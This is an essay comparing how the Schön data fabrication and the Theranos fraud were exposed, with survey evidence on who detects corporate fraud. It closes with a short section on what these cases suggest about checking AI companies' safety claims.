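According to *Lessons from Schon* (2009), a press release from the Institute of Physics, two of Schön's colleagues, Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo, came across duplicated data while working on a patent application. They had developed a gentle way of making electrical contact with organic molecules and were using one of Schön's papers to show how new their method was. The former manager credits Loo's remarkable memory for the discovery.

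In April 2002, researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a Princeton physicist who had once worked there, that the final graphs in two of Schön's papers looked alike. The papers were the previous autumn's most celebrated, on transistors made from a layer of molecules and from individual molecules, and the graphs were supposed to show different devices. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reported that when one curve was laid over the other, the noise at both ends matched down to each wiggle.

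Sohn and Paul McEuen of Cornell University stayed up late comparing more of Schön's graphs. McEuen found the same pattern at one end of a curve in a paper from February 2000, about a transistor made from a pentacene crystal. That graph's scale was five times larger, according to Physics World's *Molecular electronics claims called into question* (2002). He and Sohn then found two more sets of matching curves. The suspect figures came from six papers in three journals, and Schön was the only author common to all of them.

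Noise is the small random error in every measurement. It comes from sources such as heat and electrical interference, and it changes from one reading to the next. Suppose a graph has 40 points, and at each one the noise is equally likely to push the reading above or below its true value. The chance that a second experiment would produce the same sequence of ups and downs is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The chance that the sizes of the errors would match too is far smaller. Even a second measurement of the same device would produce different noise, and the repeated graphs were supposed to show different materials.

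The chemist R. Stephen Berry, writing for the American Physical Society, could think of no way to get two identical sets of noise except by presenting the same data twice. A faulty instrument could in principle put the same bump in every graph, but such a fault should have affected whole curves, and the pentacene graph matched the others at only one end.

The match proved that at least one of the graphs was false, but not which one or whether anyone had meant to deceive. Schön blamed a clerical error and sent Science a replacement figure. Monroe allows that someone might once attach the wrong figure with the wrong label through gross negligence. But some of the copies had curves missing, and others had been multiplied by a whole number or had a reversed sign, which picking up the wrong file by accident would not explain.

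At the beginning of May, Sohn, McEuen and three other physicists sent their findings to Bell Labs and to the journals. The graphs also circulated widely among researchers as slides, which people printed on transparent sheets and overlaid. Anyone who could read the journals could make this check, much as anyone can now compare an AI company's published documents. Many physicists found the overlaid graphs proof enough, according to Monroe, but others still hoped for an innocent explanation.

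### The Beasley committee

In late May, Bell Labs appointed five scientists to investigate possible misconduct, the validity of the data and whether Schön and his coauthors had used proper methods. Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University chaired the group. Two members had ties to the company. Herwig Kogelnik worked at Bell Labs, and Monroe worked at a business that Lucent had spun off. Beasley defended the choice, saying insiders could help the others understand the institution.

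Bell Labs had no policy on research misconduct, so the committee followed the federal policy that binds American universities. Goodstein explains that this set the standard of proof at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The members waited several weeks for documents, partly because they wanted Lucent to protect them against lawsuits first. They then received a thick binder on the company's earlier internal inquiries, as well as emails to, from and about Schön. Monroe says they had no easy way to check whether the emails were complete.

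By June 20, when the committee stopped accepting new complaints, people had challenged 25 papers with 20 coauthors. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) reduces the complaints to 24 allegations of three kinds: that data had been reused for a different material or device, that results were too precise to be real, and that results contradicted known physics.

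The committee could not check the published graphs against the original measurements. Schön had kept no proper laboratory records and had deleted almost all his raw data files, supposedly because his old computer lacked memory. No working devices survived. Schön said they had been damaged in measurement, damaged in transit or thrown away. The machine in Konstanz no longer produced the exceptional insulating layers. The committee therefore concluded that nobody could directly confirm or refute the claims.

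However, Bell Labs had electronic drafts of many of the papers that still contained the numbers behind the graphs, so the committee could compare the data exactly. One figure in the polythiophene paper showed how the plastic's resistance changed with temperature at four levels of charge. The committee found that dividing the numbers in one of the curves for the two highest levels by 3.96 gave the numbers in the other, except at one point. Only the curve for the highest level was supposed to show superconductivity. Schön admitted that the data were invalid but could not explain how they had arisen, and the committee called this a "clear, unambiguous case of scientific misconduct".

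Schön had invented other curves without doing any experiment. In a paper on carbon-60, he had replaced most of the measurements in one curve with the output of a mathematical formula. "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better," he told the committee. McEuen had found curves reused in place of others, but he hadn't known that some were invented, and he was shocked by "this other layer of stuff".

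The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations. Six more were troubling but unproven, and two had no clear connection to a publication. Schön admitted mistakes but denied meaning to mislead anyone. He insisted that he had observed the effects, saying, "I am convinced that they are real" (Durrani, 2002, *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*).

Beasley's committee cleared all the coauthors of misconduct. Schön had made the devices and measurements almost entirely alone, and no coauthor or other colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. The committee had more difficulty deciding whether the coauthors should have checked more, because it could find no accepted standard. It judged that they had mostly met their responsibilities but left Batlogg's case open. Physics Today reports that the committee credited him with acting properly once he heard explicit concerns,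 but wondered whether he should have demanded exceptional proof of such extraordinary results.

Batlogg compared himself to a passenger in a car whose driver runs a red light. Sohn replied that Batlogg had been the licensed driver and Schön the learner. Her comparison is better, because Batlogg was a senior scientist who recruited Schön and presented the results at conferences. But much of the fault lay in how physicists collaborated. Kloc supplied crystals to groups around the world and could not have watched every measurement made with them.

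### Retractions and the doctorate

Bell Labs withdrew six US patent applications based on the work, along with the corresponding foreign ones. It wrote to the eight journals that had published the compromised papers, but left the retractions to the coauthors. In all, journals withdrew 21 of Schön's papers, according to Reich's article *The rise and fall of a physics fraudster* (2009).

A few days after its deadline, the Beasley committee received another complaint, which suggested that Schön had begun copying curves as a student. Monroe found the evidence persuasive, though the committee never examined it. In 2003 a University of Konstanz committee found inconsistencies in several of Schön's student papers but no proof of deliberate manipulation. The university revoked his doctorate in 2004 anyway, on the grounds that his later conduct had made him "unworthy" of it. A court ruled against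 the university in 2010, but that decision was overturned in 2011.

### Did science correct itself?

Two days after the report came out, Goodstein wrote that "the system worked". Berry argued that an important error will eventually come to light because anyone who builds on a false result has to do something that tests it. *Fraud Happens*, an article in The Scientist, suggested that a more ambitious fraud may be discovered sooner for the same reason.

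Reich disagrees. In a passage reprinted in *A physics fraudster's story* (2009), she accepts that science was corrected, "but not by itself". Dozens of laboratories had tried to repeat the work and many people had doubts, but only a couple of researchers blew the whistle, prompted by an unlikely pattern in the data. Reich also found that institutions had made the fraud easier. Kaiser reports that Reich obtained correspondence about 17 of Schön's submissions. *Science* published his papers more than 25% faster than its average, and at least once its editors accepted a paper on a single referee's report, against their written policy.

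The philosopher Pigliucci (2009), in *Scientific misconduct and the nature of science*, thought Reich had drawn exactly the wrong conclusion from her own evidence. But the two sides are partly answering different questions. Berry separates whether a result is true from whether someone cheated. On the first question, the optimists have a good case. By early 2002 many physicists had serious doubts about Schön's results, and if no one had ever noticed the graphs, the field would probably have given up on them. Natelson says later researchers made better organic crystals and found other ways to reach charge densities like those Schön reported, but never found superconductivity in the crystals or the plastic Schön had described.

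On the second question, Reich is more convincing. Failed replications alone would probably have left Schön with a reputation for irreproducible work or a lost technique, rather than for fraud. The proof depended on his carelessness. He could easily have used a computer to add fresh random noise to each invented curve, and then there would have been no matching wiggles to find. He would still have faced suspicion, since some of his data fitted theory too well. The committee judged that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get the precision he reported in one unpublished paper. But suspiciously good data are easier to explain away than the same noise in two experiments.

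The exposure also depended on someone comparing the graphs. The two molecular-transistor papers appeared in different journals, so the same referees may not have seen both. But the polythiophene paper, published in March 2001, had its duplicates in a single figure. Natelson studied that paper closely and spent months trying to reproduce it, and he was embarrassed to learn more than a year later that he had missed them. A reader looking for physics in a graph doesn't usually check whether one line is a copy of another. ChemEd X's *Plastic Fantastic*, a review of Reich's book, credits the exposure to an informal group of sceptical readers rather than to referees, editors or supervisors.

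Those readers could establish from published papers that something was badly wrong, but the committee needed files and interviews that only Bell Labs could provide to identify the invented curves and clear the coauthors. Monroe recalls that Lucent had no legal obligation to release the report but published all of it after its lawyers and managers checked it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was less open. That same year, it investigated the claimed discovery of new chemical elements and fired the physicist Victor Ninov, but Goodstein noted that it had not made its report public.

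Lucent may have had little choice but to appoint outsiders. Its managers had handled their earlier doubts about Schön privately, and he had gone on publishing. This time the complaint had also gone to the journals, and physicists elsewhere already had copies of the graphs. Monroe still wonders whether Lucent would have ordered the same investigation if Sohn and McEuen had raised the matter less publicly.

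## Theranos, 2015: employees, a reporter and laboratory inspectors

Schön's critics could work from his published papers, but Theranos, a Californian company that sold blood tests to the public from 2013 to 2016, published almost nothing about how well its tests worked. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, promised hundreds of tests from a few drops of fingertip blood, but the company's device never ran more than 12 types of test for patients. Some employees knew by early 2014 that the device was unreliable. The public found out in October 2015, when The Wall Street Journal printed what former employees had told its reporter John Carreyrou. Federal inspectors had begun inspecting the laboratory a few weeks earlier, and their findings eventually led Theranos to cancel every result the device had produced.

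### Twelve tests out of more than 200

Laboratories normally draw tubes of blood from a vein and run them through large commercial machines. Holmes claimed to have miniaturized the laboratory. According to the fraud complaint against her by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2018), she told a national pharmacy chain in 2010 that Theranos could run hundreds of tests from a finger prick in under an hour. She also said it could do about 90% of the tests that a large central laboratory could. The complaint calls the chain "Pharmacy A", which the Los Angeles Times (2018) took to be Walgreens.

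Theranos had a working device, usually called the Edison, but it could perform only tests that use antibodies to detect a substance, and only on one sample at a time. A more ambitious machine, the miniLab, was supposed to handle other kinds of test. It was not ready when Theranos opened its service in a Walgreens store in Palo Alto in September 2013, and the company never used it on a patient's sample. Two months before the opening, Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, asked engineers to modify commercial analysers, which normally test blood from a vein, so they would accept fingertip samples.

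At its peak, the Edison ran 12 of the more than 200 tests Theranos offered, or about 6%. The modified analysers ran another 50 to 60. For the remaining 100 or more, the company used the same standard machines as its competitors or sent the samples to other laboratories.

Standard machines can give reliable results if a laboratory runs them properly, but the fingertip tests had problems of their own. Theranos diluted its tiny samples and ran existing kinds of test on them, according to the statistician Andrew Gelman's notes on *Bad Blood* (2018), Carreyrou's book about the case. A small fraction of a drop does not hold enough blood for that to work. According to Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's appeal judgment, *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), Adam Rosendorff, who directed the laboratory until late 2014, explained in court that pricking a finger is also more likely than a needle in the arm to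 burst red blood cells, and that what leaks out can distort a result.

Investors heard none of this while Holmes and Balwani raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015. Forbes valued the company at $9 billion, according to KQED. Holmes and Balwani projected revenue of more than $100 million for 2014, but actual revenue was little more than $100,000. Holmes also falsely told several investors that the US military had used the technology in Afghanistan. Theranos earned about $300,000 from its three defence contracts.

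### How Theranos kept outsiders from checking

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for criticizing weak medical research, publicly questioned Theranos early on. In *Stealth research*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Ioannidis (2015) pointed out that Theranos had appeared in Fortune, Forbes and The Wall Street Journal but not in the scientific literature. That January, he searched a database of medical papers and found only two by Theranos employees, both on unrelated subjects. He wrote that research conducted this way "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted" (quoted in BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos's Approach to Science*). The Stanford Daily reported that Theranos's lawyers tried to persuade him to recant or soften the criticism, and that he refused.

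Ioannidis had established that nobody outside the company could know whether the tests worked, but he could not show that they didn't. In 2022, Salon's *Why "stealth research" is the bane of scientific inquiry* used his phrase to make the same complaint about Google's language model LaMDA, which outsiders could not test at the time.

According to an investor's lawsuit quoted by Fortune (2016), Holmes and Balwani said Theranos had spent ten years in "stealth mode" because they wanted to launch only when it could offer every test its competitors did. They also demanded secrecy to protect trade secrets.

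The company also avoided official review of its devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to clear blood-testing equipment before anyone sells it, but had traditionally exempted tests that a laboratory develops and uses itself. Holmes argued that Theranos qualified for this exemption because it was not selling its machines. She told investors that the company was seeking FDA approval voluntarily, but the SEC found that FDA officials had been telling her since late 2013 that approval was necessary.

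Even Walgreens, a business partner, could not inspect Theranos's laboratory. It had hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to assess the technology. Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* that Hunter asked to see the laboratory during a visit in 2010 and Holmes refused. She also rejected his proposal to compare Theranos's results with those of Stanford's hospital. Walgreens later agreed to keep Hunter out of its meetings with Theranos. Gelman blames the chain's "fear of missing out", since a competitor might have signed the deal instead.

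Theranos offered demonstrations instead of a real check. In the summer of 2013, staff pricked the fingers of Walgreens executives in a room containing Edisons and miniLabs, then secretly ran some of the tests on modified commercial analysers. Holmes also had employees fill a room of the clinical laboratory with rows of miniLabs and led the executives through it, although the machines were fit only for research. According to Nguyen, staff sometimes set the device to run what they called a "null protocol" for investors and other important guests. The machine appeared to be analysing the guest's blood while staff tested some of the samples elsewhere.

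Some investors tried to check Theranos's product by taking a doctor's order to a Walgreens store. If the order included tests that Theranos could not do from a finger prick, Holmes told employees to remove those tests. People assessing a product can't learn much from trying it if the company knows they are assessing it and controls which product they see.

Theranos also faked independent validation. It gave investors folders of reports on its technology that carried drug companies' logos. Holmes admitted that she had added logos herself, including those of Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Representatives of the companies testified that they had neither validated the technology nor allowed Theranos to use their logos on the reports.

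### What the employees knew

Erika Cheung joined Theranos in October 2013, soon after university, and worked with the Edison. Before testing a patient's blood, she checked the device with a control, a sample whose contents the laboratory already knew. *Startup Ethics*, a study of the conduct of Theranos's scientists and engineers, describes one such check before a vitamin D test. The standard deviation measures how widely readings normally scatter, and the device failed if its reading was more than two standard deviations from the known value. It failed twice, and a colleague from research and development then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out a result.

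If a device works and its errors follow the usual bell curve, about one control in 20 should fall outside the accepted range by chance. Two failures in a row should happen about once in 500 attempts. Cheung testified that roughly one control in four failed. She also testified that staff often deleted outliers to make a failed check pass, and that Theranos had no definition of an outlier. Anyone who can delete inconvenient readings after seeing them can make almost any device pass. The trial judge thought people needed no expertise to draw a conclusion from the failures, just as a user can tell that something is wrong with a toaster model if every toaster of that model keeps burning the bread.

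US laboratories must also pass proficiency tests, in which an outside organisation sends samples and compares the laboratory's results with the correct ones or with those of other laboratories. Federal rules require staff to treat these samples like any patient's. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran them on commercial machines, even when it used its own devices to run the same tests for patients. The official scores therefore did not measure the Edison's accuracy. When staff ran the samples on both the Edison and commercial machines, the results differed widely.

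In March 2014, Tyler Shultz, a young colleague of Cheung's, reported this problem under a false name to New York State's health department, which runs a proficiency-testing programme. An official replied that the practice he described would be a form of cheating, but no public action followed. Shultz also complained to Holmes, received a scornful answer from Balwani, and resigned in April.

Rosendorff had also raised concerns with Holmes and Balwani before he left that November. A few months later, a pathologist who wrote a blog alerted Carreyrou to the company. Cheung and Shultz both talked to Carreyrou, but Rosendorff became his most important source.

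Theranos tried to frighten Cheung and Tyler Shultz into silence. Its lawyers, from David Boies's firm, threatened to sue Cheung in a letter that a stranger delivered to an address she had given to almost nobody. Tyler's grandfather, George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the company's board. When Tyler visited him in 2015 to discuss the dispute, two Theranos lawyers were waiting upstairs with legal papers. Tyler refused to sign a statement naming Carreyrou's other sources. His parents spent more than $400,000 on his lawyers, and someone without that family support might well have signed.

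A single former employee is also easy to discredit. At Holmes's trial, her lawyers questioned Rosendorff for nearly four and a half days and attacked his competence. But several people who had held different jobs described the same failures. Nguyen relied on this when she ruled that any mistake in admitting one expert's opinions had not affected the verdict.

### The Wall Street Journal report

Reporters had helped build the company's reputation. A September 2013 article in The Wall Street Journal described its methods as faster, cheaper and more accurate than conventional ones. Fortune reported in June 2014 that Theranos did not buy analysers from other companies. Both articles relied on interviews with Holmes, who then put copies in the folders for investors.

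Carreyrou's October 2015 article also drew on several former employees, internal emails and patients' medical records, according to BioSpace's *Theranos Refutes Scathing Wall Street Journal About its Blood Testing Technology*. He reported that the Edison and commercial machines had given different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. When staff showed Balwani the discrepancies, he ordered them to report only the results from the commercial machines. One former senior employee told Carreyrou that the Edison was running only 15 tests at the end of 2014. The SEC later gave a similar figure, a maximum of 12.

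Boies sent the Journal several letters trying to stop the article. In the third, which Gelman quotes, he objected that Carreyrou's thesis required all the academic, scientific and medical recognition of Theranos to be wrong. Gelman answers that the famous people who endorsed the company were relying on one another, so having many of them added little evidence. Holmes also complained about the story to Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the Journal and who had invested about $125 million in Theranos. Carreyrou says Murdoch left the matter to his editors.

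The article made the employees' suspicions public and much harder to dismiss, but it did not settle whether they were right. Theranos published a long rebuttal, and readers could not inspect the machines or the emails themselves.

### What the inspectors could demand

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) govern medical laboratories in the United States. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the law, may send inspectors without warning during working hours. The inspectors can enter every part of a laboratory, copy its records, question and observe its staff, and order them to run samples. A laboratory that refuses can lose the certificate it needs to operate.

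These powers had failed once already. In late 2013 a California state inspector visited Theranos and saw a room full of ordinary commercial machines. According to *Bad Blood*, Balwani had forbidden staff to enter or leave the room that held the Edisons, and the inspector did not find it.

In September 2015 Cheung wrote to CMS that the Edison was unreliable, that Theranos cheated on proficiency tests and that it had misled the state inspector. CMS inspectors arrived unannounced within days and returned in November. The inspection began before Carreyrou's article appeared, but his reporting had already led him to Cheung and prompted Theranos's lawyers to contact her.

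FDA inspectors had visited Theranos in August and concluded that the nanotainer, the tiny tube in which the company collected fingertip blood, was an uncleared medical device. Theranos stopped using it for all but one test. The FDA's finding did not establish whether the test results were accurate. The FDA had also known for almost two years that Theranos was selling tests the agency thought needed clearance.

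In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that some of its practices posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health. The inspectors had found quality-control failures in tests on both the Edison and the modified analysers. Walgreens responded by suspending its use of the company's tests (Petrie-Flom Center, 2016).

The inspectors had not ruled on whether the technology was accurate, as Holmes's lawyers later pointed out. The evidence on that came from Theranos itself. Holmes hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond to CMS, and he reviewed the quality-control data for 2014 and 2015 and the original validation reports. He concluded that the Edisons had apparently not worked "from the very beginning", and that every result from them might have affected a patient. Holmes blamed the way the laboratory was run, but Das found that explanation unconvincing. Theranos voided all the Edison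 results.

CMS announced in July 2016 that it would revoke the certificate of the company's California laboratory and bar Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos appealed, but closed its laboratories that autumn and settled with the agency in 2017.

### A test by ordinary customers

The first published independent study of Theranos's tests appeared on March 28, 2016. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, by Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), compared the results of 22 common tests from Theranos and two large competitors, LabCorp and Quest. Most of the researchers worked at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. Over five days at the end of July 2015, 60 healthy adults in Arizona bought tests from all three companies. Theranos pricked their fingers, and the other two drew blood from a vein.

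12.2% of Theranos's results fell outside the normal range, compared with 8.3% for LabCorp and 7.5% for Quest, according to Fierce Biotech's *Theranos slammed again after new study points to testing flaws*. Some abnormal results are expected even among healthy people, because laboratories usually set the normal range to include about 95% of them. Theranos's cholesterol readings were also 9% lower on average than its rivals', according to The Scientist's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos*, which could lead a doctor to leave someone untreated.

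The participants had an advantage over the investors who went to Walgreens, because Theranos did not know it was being assessed. The researchers contacted the company only after they had everyone's results. They were not trying to expose it. According to BioPharma Dive, Joel Dudley, one of the senior authors, told the Washington Post that they had mainly hoped to use the technology.

Even so, the study could not have proved fraud, because the researchers compared three laboratories without knowing the true values. Fortune (2016) noted that they also found "surprising" differences between LabCorp and Quest, and Dudley said in Mount Sinai's press release that most of the variation was within clinically accepted limits. An honest laboratory with a mediocre new method could have produced the same figures. Customers also could not see which machine had tested their blood. The researchers told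 The Verge that it might have been a commercial one, while Theranos insisted that it had run all the tests on its own technology. The company's lie was largely about how it ran the tests, which the study did not measure.

The study also came too late to start the investigation. Theranos had been selling tests for almost two years when the participants gave their blood, and the paper came out five months after Carreyrou's article and two months after the CMS finding. Theranos called the study flawed and, according to a New York Times report cited by MD+DI (2016), wrote to the journal to try to block it. If someone had done the same experiment in early 2014, when Shultz was writing to New York, it could have given his complaint independent support.

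### The fraud cases

Prosecutors had to prove that Holmes and Balwani knew their statements were false, which neither the customers nor the inspectors had set out to show. Much of the evidence came from company records. In November 2013, Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. Theranos also gave its true revenue to a firm that valued its shares while giving investors far higher figures. The judge admitted the CMS report only as evidence of Holmes's knowledge and intent, and instructed jurors not to convict her merely for breaking laboratory rules.

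The SEC charged Holmes, Balwani and Theranos in March 2018. Holmes settled without admitting the allegations, paid $500,000 and gave up voting control of the company. A grand jury indicted her and Balwani in June, and Theranos dissolved later that year.

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three of them. It could not agree on three other investor charges, and it acquitted her on the charges concerning patients, although danger to patients had driven Cheung and Rosendorff to speak. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those concerning patients. Holmes received 135 months in prison and Balwani 155, and the court ordered them to repay $452 million.

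The appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025 and refused to rehear the case. In January 2026 Holmes asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence. ABC News (2026) reported that she had almost six years left to serve. Lindsay (2026) reported in TheWrap that the authorities told Holmes's victims in September that she would move to a halfway house in Texas on August 23, 2027, and serve the rest of her sentence there.

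### Who raised suspicion, who proved it and who could act

The important suspicions came from inside the company, years before the scandal. Theranos faked a demonstration in 2006, and its finance chief left after questioning it, nine years before the public learned anything. Employees needed someone who would act on what they knew. Shultz took a specific, accurate complaint to a regulator in 2014, with no visible result. Carreyrou could not sanction anyone, but he published despite the lawyers' objections.

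CMS contributed most to the proof about the device because it could compel Theranos to examine records that nobody outside the company had seen. Its inspectors might still have missed the Edisons again if Cheung had not told them what to look for. Prosecutors took another two and a half years to prove deliberate fraud, using legal powers to obtain emails and financial records. CMS could stop the testing long before then because it only had to show that the laboratory was unsafe.

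## What the three exposures needed, and what usually exposes fraud

Other laboratories could refute cold fusion with their own neutron counters, and Schön's critics found their evidence in his published graphs, but exposing Theranos took employees, a reporter and inspectors. Five conditions explain most of the difference between the cases: a product or by-product that outsiders can measure, published data detailed enough to reveal inconsistencies, records that survive, insiders who can speak without suffering too much for it, and an authority that can enter premises and compel cooperation. Larger studies suggest that insiders matter in many cases beyond these three, and that most corporate fraud goes undetected.

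| | Cold fusion | Schön | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of falsehood | Probably honest error | Invented and altered data | Unreliable tests and lies to investors |
| First suspicion | A physicist's rough calculation on the night of the announcement | Failed replications and managers' private doubts in 2001 | The finance chief's questions in 2006, then laboratory staff by early 2014 |
| Proof | Far too little radiation, including from Utah's own cells | Identical noise in graphs of different experiments, then the numbers in draft papers | The company's quality-control records, then its emails and accounts |
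| Consequence | Rejection by most physicists and no special federal funding | Dismissal and 21 retractions | Voided results, closed laboratories and two prison sentences |
| Time from claim to collapse | About six weeks | About two and a half years | Two years from first sales to the newspaper report, three to closure |
| What outsiders could reach | Materials for building their own cells | Published papers, but no working devices | Test results, but not the machines or records |
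| Conditions the exposure rested on | Measurable by-product | Published data, surviving records, insiders | Insiders, surviving records, authority |

### How the five conditions worked

Critics of cold fusion needed very little from the Utah researchers. According to a U.S. Department of Energy summary of laboratory work (1989), Sandia National Laboratories ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons. Sandia also recorded unexpected false signals of single neutrons and neutron bursts, so it mattered that many laboratories looked for the same effects.

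A product on public sale can serve the same purpose only if it reveals the fact in dispute. Anyone in Arizona could buy a Theranos test, but the result did not show which machine had produced it.

Outsiders couldn't measure Schön's devices because nobody else could make them. But he had to publish detailed curves to get into the leading journals, and those curves contained the repeated noise. A table of averages would have hidden it. Published detail also helped the critics of cold fusion, who noticed that Utah's gamma-ray peak was narrower than the detector could have produced. Theranos published almost nothing about its tests, so readers had nothing to compare.

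Records matter most when outsiders cannot produce new evidence. Two years of attempts to replicate Schön's results had produced no verdict. Beasley and colleagues then used the numbers from his draft papers and finished their investigation in four months, according to Weiss in Science News. At Theranos, quality-control data exposed the device's failings, and emails helped to convict the company's managers.

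Speaking up about Theranos was much riskier than speaking up about Schön. Schön's colleagues could simply alert a physicist at another institution, but Theranos's former employees faced legal threats that not everyone could have afforded to resist.

Only the Theranos case depended on an authority with legal powers. In the Schön case, Bell Labs could search its own files. The cold fusion panel published its final report six months after most physicists had made up their minds.

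Measurements and published data can each expose a false claim without an insider's help. Insiders, records and inspectors work better together. An earlier inspection of Theranos, done without an insider's help, failed to expose the company, as did an insider's complaint that didn't lead to an inspection.

### Who usually detects fraud

Three famous cases are a biased sample, so the comparison needs testing against larger samples. After Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, was exposed for inventing data, Stroebe, Postmes and Spears examined known scientific frauds in *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (2012). They asked whether peer review and replication detect fraud in practice, and found that whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of the cases. Schön's exposure fits that pattern better than it fits the idea that science corrects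 itself through replication.

They used a convenience sample, meaning cases that were easy to collect, so their sample cannot give a reliable percentage for science as a whole. It is also little help in judging how well replication removes false results, since a faked finding that a field quietly abandons would not appear in a list of frauds.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only large companies, removed dismissed cases and small settlements, and ended with 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news items per case to find out who had prompted the exposure. For the energy company Enron, they credited a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

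In 64 of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and stock analysts about 14%. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors 10.5%, and the SEC, which polices securities fraud, only 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, probably because a bigger scandal does more for a reporter's career.

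The 17% figure for employees is probably too low, because an employee's secret tip could appear in the data as someone else's discovery. Almost all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the alleged frauds may have been mistakes or negligence.

Money seems to affect who comes forward. Under a US law on false claims against the government, a person who supplies relevant information can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. Such claims are common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But in 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person allegedly lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

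Auditors had good access but poor incentives. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14–15% when someone else exposed the fraud. After a new auditing standard in 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that new legal protections for whistleblowers had any effect, though their data ended only two years after Congress passed them.

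Tips matter even more in frauds against employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, asks each member about the largest such case they have recently investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and internal audit, the next most common source, uncovered 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%, so employees' tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases.

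These figures are a weaker guide to misleading public claims. In 90% of the cases someone stole or misused the employer's assets. Employers normally want to hear about that, but a company that is misleading the public may not want to hear reports of it. False financial statements, the closest category, made up only 6% of the cases. The survey also counted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud, and most respondents worked inside a single organisation, where they would hear many of the tips. Seniority seems to help people avoid detection, as frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with eight for ordinary employees.

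### The frauds that nobody finds

All these studies start with discovered frauds, so they can show how those frauds came to light but not how often each kind of check fails. Suppose companies make 1,000 false claims. For 100 of them, outsiders can measure a by-product, and they catch 90. The other 900 depend on insiders, who expose 180. Insiders then account for two-thirds of all exposures, even though they expose only one in five of the claims that depend on them.

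Some frauds are discovered but never become public. The media were alerted after the discovery in only 1% of the ACFE cases. Employers did not report 46% of the cases to the police or prosecutors, and about a third of those employers gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Good internal checks may stop other frauds before they grow, and nobody can count the frauds that such checks deter.

The five conditions have the same problem, because they come from three claims that collapsed. Other false claims may have met some of the conditions and survived. The cases provide a partial check, because each fraud went undetected for a time. The duplicated data in Schön's polythiophene paper went unnoticed for about a year, so detailed publication makes exposure possible but doesn't ensure it, because someone still has to examine the data.

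An accident in the history of auditing gives a rough estimate of how much corporate fraud stays hidden. Arthur Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies. When Enron's accounts fell apart in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while reporters and short sellers searched them for the next scandal. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, looked at frauds that had begun before this extra scrutiny and came to light during it. They assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The normal detection rate is then:

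detection rate = share of other companies with an exposed fraud ÷ share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud

If frauds emerged at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, for example, the normal detection rate would be one in three. The study's best estimate from the real data is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%, which implies that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

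The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is almost certainly too strong, but correcting it would lower the estimated normal detection rate. If the new auditors and other investigators found only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the rate elsewhere would be about 26%. The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other firms is riskier. If it were false, the calculation would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998–2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. The estimated detection rate also depends on what counts as fraud, ranging from 29% for frauds that auditors detected to 52% for cases where the SEC took enforcement action.

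Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI safety claims. The one-third figure comes from listed companies with mandatory audits and investors who could profit from finding a fraud, so it would be unwise to assume that AI companies' errors are discovered more often.

### What the conditions predict for AI

Many safety claims are easier to refute than the claims in the three older cases. Fleischmann, Schön and Holmes all said they could do something, and a critic who failed to repeat it could not be sure why. A developer more often says that a model cannot do something, or that users cannot get past a safeguard. One successful demonstration, which other people can repeat, can disprove such a claim, but only if the claim is worded definitely.

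Misleading claims about safeguards on released models should therefore be the easiest to catch, because anyone with an account can test the safeguards without warning the company. Published scores for a released model should also be fairly easy to check, if outsiders can use the same version, test and settings. Outsiders will probably check famous models more often than obscure ones.

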